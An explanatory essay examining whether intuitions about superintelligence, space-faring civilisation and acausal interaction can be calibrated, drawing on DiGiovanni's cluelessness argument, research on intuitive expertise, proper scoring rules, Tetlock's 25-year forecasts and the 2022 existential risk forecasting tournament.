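# Why superintelligence, space-faring civilisation and other universes give us no experience to calibrate intuitions about them

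## What is claimed, and about what

Impartial altruism is the view that someone who sets out to do good should give weight to every being an action affects, however distant in space or time. It has a following in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers help most. If civilisation survives and spreads beyond Earth, most of the people who will ever live will live in the future, so a law or donation that slightly changes that future may do more good or harm that way than through all its effects this decade. People who take this seriously ask how their actions affect the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work), whatever space-faring civilisation follows it and, less often, beings in other universes.

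People trying to predict their effects on high-stakes outcomes such as superintelligence have no past results to consult, so they rely largely on intuition. In June 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays that intuition is not good enough for this. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) wrote that we understand our effects on high-stakes outcomes too poorly to have precisely calibrated intuitions about them, because superintelligence, space colonisation and possible interactions with other universes have "novel and empirically inaccessible dynamics".

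The claim about intuition is one step in a longer argument by DiGiovanni, which has three premises. The first is that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign the preferred action a higher expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The second is that if your picture of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to favour either action. The third is that our picture is that coarse. He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other. The claim about intuition answers the objection that even if every explicit model of the far future is hopeless, a thoughtful person's overall sense of which action is better tends to be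 right.

DiGiovanni concedes that disputes over the last premise depend partly on intuitions that people find hard to spell out. This is awkward for an argument against intuition, but it isn't a contradiction, because he is arguing against the overall impression that one action has better total consequences than another, and he leaves room for judgement elsewhere.

The argument has drawn a lot of criticism. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran a competition for critiques of it, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges awarded several prizes but withheld the largest because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so their verdict is weak evidence that he is right.

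### The terms

An intuition here means a judgement based on pattern recognition or an overall impression rather than an explicit model, such as a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong before any test comes back. Such judgements can be excellent. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one impressed by experts' intuitions and the other by their errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them requires feedback, which is information about the outcome that reaches the person and can correct their next judgement.

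Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration alone is a low bar, because someone who assigns 50% to every claim on a long list, half of which turn out to be true, is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. DiGiovanni's phrase is "precisely calibrated", which requires intuitions precise enough to determine which of two actions has the better consequences.

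This doesn't quite require extremely exact numbers, even though one person's effect on the fate of civilisation is tiny. You can know that a seat belt lowers your risk of dying on a journey without knowing that risk to within a factor of ten, because you can judge the belt's effect directly. But your confidence about the seat belt comes from knowing what it does in a crash and from the records of many crashes.

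Large-scale consequences are the effects of an action that dominate its total value when every affected being counts. They need not be remote. An irreversible action by a government or an AI system five years from now would have large-scale consequences.

The last term is unawareness, which means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only coarsely. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call nearly the same thing "limited awareness". On their definition, you are aware of a possibility if you could factor it into a decision immediately, without more evidence or reflection. Their example is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. Those who chose hydropower arguably chose well, but they missed one of the best reasons for it because they didn't consider climate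 change. Assigning probabilities more carefully to the outcomes they did consider would not have brought climate change to their attention.

Coarse awareness is easier to overlook. Most people who think about AI have heard that "AI takes over" is a possibility, but the phrase covers a wide range of futures, some perhaps full of flourishing minds and others empty or full of suffering. Anyone who assigns it a single value is averaging over futures they have never pictured.

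### Sandwiches and the far future

If unawareness ruins judgement, it ought to ruin all judgement, since nobody can list what they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni's own test case is a sandwich. You might be missing some hypothesis on which this sandwich kills you. You eat it anyway, and he thinks you are right to, for two reasons that he turns into general conditions:

- **(A)** you have a deep understanding of the mechanisms that determine the consequences;
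- **(B)** you have evidence of consistent success in similar cases.

A applies to a cheese sandwich because you know roughly what bread and cheese do inside a body. A hidden mechanism that makes them lethal would be an extra assumption with nothing to explain, so Occam's razor, the preference for hypotheses that assume less, counts against it. B applies because you have eaten thousands of sandwiches and other people have eaten billions, with mostly minor surprises. You also get feedback, since you usually find out within a day or two if a sandwich has upset your stomach.

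Suppose you give the same few pounds to a campaign for AI regulation, hoping to improve the far future. For A, you would need to know how regulation would change what companies build, how that would change the behaviour of systems more capable than any person, and how those systems would affect everything afterwards. For B, you would need earlier campaigns whose effects on the far future somebody had checked, and there are none. DiGiovanni says we have neither A nor B for choices based on the impartial good.

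The contrast is between two questions, not two kinds of action. A and B both hold if the question is whether the sandwich will harm you, but they fail for the sandwich too if the question is whether eating it makes the whole future of the cosmos better or worse. DiGiovanni accepts this. He thinks that at present we are probably clueless, from the impartial standpoint, about how any two actions compare.

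DiGiovanni presents A and B as together *enough* to justify trusting an intuition. It doesn't follow that an intuition without them deserves no trust, because something else might support it. B can sometimes justify trust without A, as when people took aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it relieved pain. So the argument also needs the claim that nothing else supports the intuitions in question. DiGiovanni does consider other sources of support, chiefly the success of skilled forecasters on near-term questions, which he counts as weak evidence in favour of intuition. Much of the dispute is about how weak that evidence is.

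Several critics think DiGiovanni's argument still leads to a much more general scepticism. By his account, Richard Ngo objects that we also lack precise models of everyday decisions and are unaware of some of what could happen. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, but that there is a principled threshold, and a comparison fails once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture. He thinks decisions about lunch don't reach that threshold, while decisions about the far future are well past it.

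Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world or the past. He says that such a sceptic can't be argued out of the position, but the rest of us may reasonably be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true. His test case is starting a nuclear war, which he thinks we can surely expect to be worse from an impartial point of view than not starting one.

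Comparing DiGiovanni to a radical sceptic is unfair in one respect. The sceptic denies that past sandwiches are any guide to the next one, whereas DiGiovanni relies on that inference and argues that we have nothing like it for the far future. Chappell's nuclear war example is harder to dismiss. DiGiovanni has to say that the impartial case against nuclear war is unclear, and that our objection to it must rest on other moral grounds. Many readers will take that as a sign that a premise is wrong, but they couldn't tell from this which one, and the claim about intuition could still hold if the wrong premise were one of the other two.

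### Precision, not pessimism

DiGiovanni thinks that an honest estimate of an action's large-scale consequences is a range that includes both benefit and harm. Suppose you estimate how much a regulation changes the chance of some permanent catastrophe. If your range runs from a reduction of three percentage points to a reduction of one (the numbers are invented), you are sure that the regulation helps but not how much. If it runs from a reduction of three points to an increase of two, you can't say whether the regulation helps. DiGiovanni is not predicting that the future will be bad or that attempts to improve it usually backfire, so a convinced optimist about the future could agree with him.

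DiGiovanni accepts that we have some information. When a commenter, Robi Rahman, said that we can simply correct our estimates if we know they are biased, DiGiovanni answered that we have evidence of bias in several directions and no clear way to weigh it up, which he regards as quite different from having no evidence.

### The three domains

A typical question about the development of superintelligence is whether a given AI regulation makes a permanent bad outcome more or less likely. The regulation might give safety researchers time they badly need. It might also slow careful developers and let careless ones take the lead, or move the work to another country. Anyone who supports or opposes the regulation for the sake of the far future has weighed these and similar effects against each other, usually without writing anything down.

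**Civilisation after space colonisation** means the societies that might exist once humans, their descendants or AI systems have settled other star systems. Most people immediately judge that a future settled by humans would be better, in total, than one settled by AI systems that had taken control from them. Whether they are right depends on what the humans in charge and the AI systems would each come to value after long reflection, whether distant settlements would trade or fight, and what sorts of minds would exist and how their lives would go. Anyone who works to prevent an AI takeover *for the sake of the far future* relies on some view about which future would be better.

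**Other universes.** "Contact" with another universe means acausal interaction: a dependence between the choices of agents who cannot affect each other physically, which arises because they reason alike or predict each other. For example, two copies of a program on unconnected computers produce the same output when given the same input, so anyone who sees one result knows the other. If reality is large enough to contain many beings who reason much as you do, your choice may similarly be evidence about theirs. People try to work out from this whether compromising with those whose values you reject makes it more likely that similar reasoners elsewhere will compromise with values like yours, and whether that does more good than pursuing your own aims. Philosophers disagree about whether such dependences should influence a choice at all.

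### Uncertain, unprecedented, unobservable

People who call such matters unknowable may mean that they are uncertain, unprecedented or unobservable. An event is uncertain if you can't tell which of several outcomes will occur. It is unprecedented if no past cases resemble it closely enough to supply a frequency. It is unobservable to a given judge if information about its outcome can never reach them.

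Uncertainty does not by itself harm calibration. Tomorrow's rain is uncertain, yet forecasters become very well calibrated about rain. Novelty is temporary if further cases follow and people observe how they turn out. The first human heart transplant, in 1967, was unprecedented, but the surgeons learned within weeks how it had gone, and later surgeons had a precedent. Nobody ever sees what would have happened to a particular patient without an operation, but this is a familiar kind of question, and medicine addresses it by comparing large groups of similar patients, some treated and some not.

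The three domains differ more in what people could observe than DiGiovanni's phrase suggests. The arrival of superintelligence would be unprecedented, but people may well be around to see it. They would still get no second attempt if the outcome were permanent, and nobody will see how things would have gone without a particular regulation. The inhabitants of a space-faring civilisation could observe it, but they can't report back to us. Nobody here can ever observe what happens in a universe causally cut off from ours.

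DiGiovanni, however, does not think unobservability alone makes us clueless. In his *AMA* (2026), a written question-and-answer session, a reader asked whether we are clueless because we never get to observe far-future value. He answered that enough information about the cosmos, combined with good enough modelling, would in principle let us compare actions without observing it, though he thinks this standard is very hard to meet and allows that facts about causally disconnected worlds may be inaccessible even to advanced AI. His position is a little weaker than cluelessness as Chappell defines it, the view that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated. He also doubts that good calibration on questions that resolve within years would carry over to the far future with the precision required. If he is right, a track record can't meet condition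 B, and everything depends on condition A, whether anyone can understand the mechanisms well enough without ever observing them.

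## How feedback calibrates judgement, and how much of it is needed

DiGiovanni's condition B requires consistent success in similar cases. Such a record is evidence that someone's judgement is good, and they usually developed that judgement by working through the same cases.

A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit might notice something about a baby's colour or feeding (the cue) and suspect an infection (the judgement). A blood test then shows whether she was right (the outcome), and she gives that sign more or less weight next time (the correction). After hundreds of babies (the repetition), she can glance into a cot and feel that something is wrong before she can say why.

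Kahneman and Klein take their account of intuition from the psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote that it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby has an infection is doing much the same thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog. Neonatal nurses could spot infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't tell researchers how. The researchers then took them through particular cases and drew up a list of cues. Some were new to the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. This is good evidence that the nurses' intuitions were based on real signs of infection.

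The amount of repetition needed to develop good judgement varies widely. By one estimate, chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, by which time they can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A child, by contrast, doesn't need thousands of examples to learn to tell dogs from cats.

Klein's own research began with fire commanders, who direct crews at the scene of a fire. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, each about a non-routine fire that had demanded expertise. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At over 80% of these points, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. Commanders usually imagined carrying out the action first, and changed it if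 they foresaw a problem. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options, but found signs of this at fewer than 12% of the points.

The interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and tried other explanations only when that one failed, so leading questions probably didn't produce this result. But the interviewers studied how commanders decide, not how often they are right, and researchers in this tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. The study is therefore stronger evidence that commanders rely on intuition than that their intuition is accurate.

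Kahneman and Klein argue that intuitive judgement can be accurate when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues people could in principle identify have a stable relationship to what happens next, or to what an action will achieve. People must also have learned those regularities through long practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they learn which bets are favourable. Stock pickers have fewer reliable cues to learn from, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

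### Confidence without skill

In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Pairs of psychologists watched the candidates tackle a difficult group task and tried to work out who was a leader and who was merely boastful. Kahneman felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do in training and combat. According to the profile *Daniel Kahneman, psychologist who transformed economic thinking*, staff from the officer school met the psychologists each month to tell them how their predictions had turned out. The predictions were close to worthless every time, but the feeling of insight persisted, and Kahneman named it the "illusion of validity".

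These psychologists had many cases and regular feedback, but they seem to have lacked a cue worth learning, since how someone performs in an exercise in a field may have very little to do with how they will later command soldiers. The psychologists could learn from the feedback that they had no skill, but they couldn't use it to become skilled.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign that an intuition is right. People feel confident when their information hangs together, even if it is flimsy and redundant. Wrong intuitions also feel just like right ones. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get this wrong, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. So a strong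 feeling that some action improves the far future is, by itself, poor evidence that it does.

Even excellent feedback doesn't always eliminate overconfidence. Tournament chess players have public ratings that update with their results. For *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 of them, with nearly 19 years of tournament experience on average. The typical player claimed to be 89 points stronger than their rating, and within a year only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. The top-rated players were calibrated. Many of the others were presumably good at choosing moves, but judging their own strength is a different task.

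Professionals often judge some parts of their work better than others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors who are reliable on unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman worried most about professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

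Formulas often predict better than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The formulas did better in 63, the humans in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Formulas do well where cues are weak, because they can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. But building one requires a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, so formulas of this sort can't help where intuition fails for lack of data.

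### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, so he went round the ward doing this and announcing who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he was not washing his hands and was giving his patients typhoid.

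The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In kind environments, feedback is plentiful and accurate. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the distinction more exactly, by how well the setting in which people learn matches the setting in which they apply what they have learned. Its running example is a personnel manager who has used a test to choose staff and wants to know whether to keep trusting it.

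| How past cases compare with new ones | The personnel manager's situation |
|---|---|
| They match exactly (kind) | The test predicts job performance perfectly. |
| They match apart from random error (kind) | The test predicts performance imperfectly. |
| Past cases leave out some of what the manager needs to know about (wicked) | The firm never hired low scorers, so nobody knows how they would have done. |
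| New cases cover only part of the past range (wicked) | The local university has lowered its admission standards and the best candidates have gone, but the manager hasn't noticed. |
| The two overlap, but something systematic separates them (wicked) | The firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, so they do better than their ability alone would explain. |
| They have nothing in common (wicked) | The manager judges applicants by their looks, which are unrelated to performance. |

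The typhoid doctor, like the manager whose recruits have mentors, was learning from outcomes he had helped to cause.

More experience reduces random error, which tends to average out. It may do nothing for a systematic mismatch, and it can make things worse, since every new patient gave the doctor another reason to trust his method. So the number of cases someone has seen is a poor measure of expertise unless you also know how those cases reached them. For example, people thinking of starting a business hear mostly about the firms that survived, and a manager who drops a new process after a bad first week never finds out whether it would have worked.

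A judge also lacks relevant cases when a question goes beyond the range of anything observed so far. An intuition about the far future, trained on human affairs up to now, is at best in this position. Hogarth and colleagues say that people often assume new cases will resemble old ones. Knowing that cases are missing may help little, because it is unclear how to correct for observations nobody has made. This supports DiGiovanni's reply to Robi Rahman that you can know you are biased without knowing what the unbiased estimate would be.

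Change doesn't always make an environment wicked. People learn the seasons because they change in a pattern that people can observe. An argument that deeper patterns, in economics or evolution for example, will also hold in the far future would defend intuitions about it by appealing to theory, which is condition A.

### Keeping score

Weather forecasting is the classic example of successful calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures, and concluded that forecasters could do this reliably.

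To give feedback on a probability you need a scoring rule. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so if you say 70% you score 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever actually happened. Higher is better, up to a maximum of zero, and if you call something impossible and it happens you score minus infinity. Both rules are "proper", which means you get the best expected score by stating the probability you really believe (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*).

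The Brier score also penalises forecasters who are calibrated but unhelpful. In an example from *Calibeating* (2022), it rains every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25, while one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one scores a perfect 0. They differ in resolution, the ability to tell the cases where something will happen from the cases where it won't.

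People can learn calibration quickly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. The volunteers improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, an exploratory study of 153 business students forecasting American college football, found that under half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. Its results were more encouraging about transfer, suggesting that generic training can work across domains.

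If such training transfers all the way to the far future, people who have had it will stop saying 90% when they should say 60%. That is useful, but they still won't know which of two regulations is better. Resolution depends on cues, and if you have no useful cues about whether an action helps or harms, a calibrated answer is something like 50%. DiGiovanni's opponents need to be able to tell good actions from bad ones by intuition, so evidence that calibration transfers gives them only part of what they need.

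Scoring forecasts also gets harder as events get rarer. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and you say 1%. Your forecast is ten times too high, but your expected Brier score is only 0.000081 worse than if you had said 0.1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends taking into account that the Brier score depends on the absolute gap between two forecasts, while the log score reflects the relative gap.

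The log score gives an infinite penalty when an event assigned zero probability happens. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training AI systems to forecast events, considers capping the penalty by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, and shows that the capped score is no longer proper. A system would score best by giving zero to everything rarer than that, so it would never learn to tell one in two thousand from one in a million. The Brier score needs no cap because its penalty is always finite.

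### How many outcomes it takes

The amount of feedback needed depends on how fine a distinction you want to draw. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% a hundred times, the event will usually happen between 61 and 79 times. From a hundred outcomes, you can therefore detect that a forecaster's 70% really means 50%, but often not that it means 65%.

MacKay imagines a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question, competing against someone who knows the true probabilities. When the true probability is 50%, the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions, and about 2% over 400. MacKay won his department's 64-match forecasting tournament for the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002. He thinks a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before we can be nearly sure they were the best forecaster, and says he was probably lucky.

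**Rare events.** Suppose two people disagree about whether an activity has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of disaster each time. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. A safe trial has a probability of 0.999 if the lower figure is right and 0.99 if the higher one is, so the ratio is about 1.009, which is almost no evidence. For independent trials the ratios multiply, so after n safe trials the ratio is (0.999/0.99)ⁿ, which reaches 20 at about n = 331. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would then be about 95% confident in the lower one.

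When two possible risks are both small, the number of safe trials needed to favour the lower one by 20 to 1 is roughly three divided by the difference between them. Telling a risk of 0.1% from a risk of one in a million would take about 3,000 safe trials. Airlines and hospitals have trials in these numbers.

An event that happens only once may provide little evidence for choosing between even very different estimates of its risk. Suppose a civilisation goes through a dangerous transition, one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and another at 10%, and all goes well. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1 in favour of the lower estimate, so someone who started out undecided between the two should now be about 64% confident in the lower one. Five safe transitions would raise the ratio to almost 19 to 1, but the civilisation goes through only one. A catastrophe would have been stronger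 evidence, favouring the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but there might have been nobody left to learn from it.

DiGiovanni's argument concerns which of two actions is better, and learning this from results alone takes many outcomes. Suppose a precaution cuts the risk of some accident from 10% to 9%. You would need about 4,650 cases with the precaution and 4,650 without it to have a 95% chance of seeing a lower accident rate in the cases with it. If you understand how the precaution works, you may need far fewer, as with the seat belt.

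### Forecasters F and G

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to trust about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, and F always states it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster. They ask how many forecasts we would need for a 95% chance that F has the better score.

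They answer that it takes on the order of a hundred million with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score, and conclude that a forecaster's habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The calculation assumes that F and G forecast *different* events. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from which events each forecast and how those turned out, and F's tiny advantage has to be detected despite that noise. Its figures are also orders of magnitude that omit constant factors. Including the constants gives about 2 billion for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

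But we don't need to give F and G different questions. Tournament organisers know that comparing forecasters on different questions makes for bad comparisons. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people on an open forecasting site could get good scores by choosing easy questions, so it standardises scores within each question.

If F and G answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels. They give identical forecasts whenever the true probability p is at least 1%, so those events contribute nothing to the difference between their scores. When p is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)². The average over all events is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. The difference on a single event has variance 4p(1 − p)(0.01 − p)², from a formula MacKay gives. Averaging this over all events and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

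F's expected lead per event is therefore about 1/173 of a standard deviation. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average lead, which takes (1.645 × 173)², or about 81,000 events. This calculation uses the bell curve, which slightly underestimates the number needed because so few of the unlikely events happen, so 100,000 is a safer figure.

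| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure (different events) | With constants included (different events) | Same events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | about 100 million | about 2 billion | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 2 trillion | about 100,000 |

Of 100,000 events, only about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that 10 of these will happen, and on average 5 do. Someone who suspected G of exaggerating small risks could ask about only those 1,000 events. So the error is detectable, and the original figure for the Brier score is too high by a factor of about ten million.

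This doesn't justify trusting forecasts of human extinction. G's answers to a thousand questions about unlikely events will show whether G exaggerates the risks of those events, but someone could be excellent at forecasting earthquakes and airline crashes and still exaggerate the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this argument, which is better than the one about F and G. More forecasts of the same kind can't solve the problem, because the cases people learned from differ from the case they are judging.

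### What a domain must supply

For feedback to calibrate intuitions about some subject, the subject has to provide four things:

- **Repetition.** There must be enough cases for the distinction in question, perhaps a few hundred to check general overconfidence and thousands to detect a small difference between two actions. The cases also need to be fairly independent. A thousand mortgages that all fail in the same crash teach a lender much less than a thousand that fail for separate reasons.
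- **Timely outcomes.** The judge has to find out what happened, clearly enough to know whether they were right and soon enough to use it in later judgements.
- **Regularity.** The cues must go on predicting the outcomes. They can do so weakly, but then the judge needs more cases, or a formula.
- **Similarity between training and use.** The cases someone learns from must resemble the ones they will judge, and they must reach the judge without systematic gaps or distortions, including any that the judge causes.

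## The record of long-range forecasts and substitutes for missing feedback

We will never learn how our guesses about the far future turned out. But people have long made forecasts of ten years or more, and many of these can now be checked. If judgement were worthless at ten or twenty-five years, there would be little reason to trust it further out. If it has some value at that range, we can look for the reasons.

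In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for the record of long-range forecasts on behalf of a foundation that makes such forecasts about its own grants. He found it hard to learn much from the results.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that between 1971 and 1991 people would be using a central data storage facility "with wide access". The internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on how "wide" is interpreted. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check this found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, and there was some doubt about what counts as a city.

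Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to judge calibration. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they said 50% each time, but badly calibrated if they said 90%. Forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple rule, so nobody could tell how hard they had been to make. In many exercises nobody planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try. Muehlhauser found no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that had none of these problems.

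### Bombs and borders

The closest thing to a proper test comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting probabilities from political experts. His 2005 book had almost no data on forecasts beyond five years, although people sometimes cite it as proof that experts can't see further ahead than that. But he had also asked experts for longer forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

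In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 forecasters about 21 potential nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters about a similar list. This group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would move or particular regions would break away. Some forecasters were specialists who had worked professionally on the topic in question, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

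India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Over 25 years, there was a change in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, reports accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

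| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and generalists alike | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts were hardly less accurate for more distant dates. They also beat a rule of always predicting the true frequency of change, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. On borders, specialists and generalists both beat that rule too, but the specialists did no better than the generalists.

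The nuclear specialists' advantage was mostly in resolution, the ability to tell cases apart. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists' resolution score was twice as high. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and Taiwan 1%, while the generalists gave 51% and 7%. DiGiovanni's opponents need this skill, and here people showed it over a 25-year range.

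The political scientist Daniel Treisman explains the contrast between the two topics with what he calls causal regularity. To build a nuclear bomb, a state needs certain materials and skills and a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions, whereas borders move for many different local reasons. Expertise should help most when a process is regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone understands it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that sanctions would not overcome nationalism in South Asia and North Korea, but that Israel and the United States would make it difficult to build a bomb in the Middle East. That reasoning held for the next 25 years.

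Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data. They chose slow-moving variables, in which change was uncommon but did happen, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result depends heavily on three countries. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance, and it had not tested a weapon by 2022.

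The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 11% within 25 years and the generalists at 18%, so the specialists scored better when no such attack came. Their better record doesn't help us choose between the two groups' 100-year forecasts, which were nearly the same, averaging 40% for the specialists and 42% for the generalists. The record is also weak evidence, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack. If an attack had come, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists.

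So distance in time doesn't by itself defeat judgement, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim that it does. He says that good judgement depends on the possible pathways being few and familiar, and he thinks we understand our effects on even the next ten years of AI poorly. The nuclear specialists came close to meeting both conditions, because they knew how states build bombs and had four decades of cases to learn from.

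### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are forecasters with a record of high accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. According to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

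Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had moved much after four months of discussion, although the organisers paid participants for persuading each other. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. This would explain why the participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. We would also expect these answers from people who sincerely believe that AI will look ordinary until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

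Neither group's median is very reliable. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds (one in so many) instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, which is plausible. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be far larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

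By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows how much both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
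| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, we could multiply their likelihood ratios, and together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect rapid progress in language models, so they may be worth little more than a single result, which would favour the experts' picture by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That picture also covers only how fast AI improves, and someone could be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

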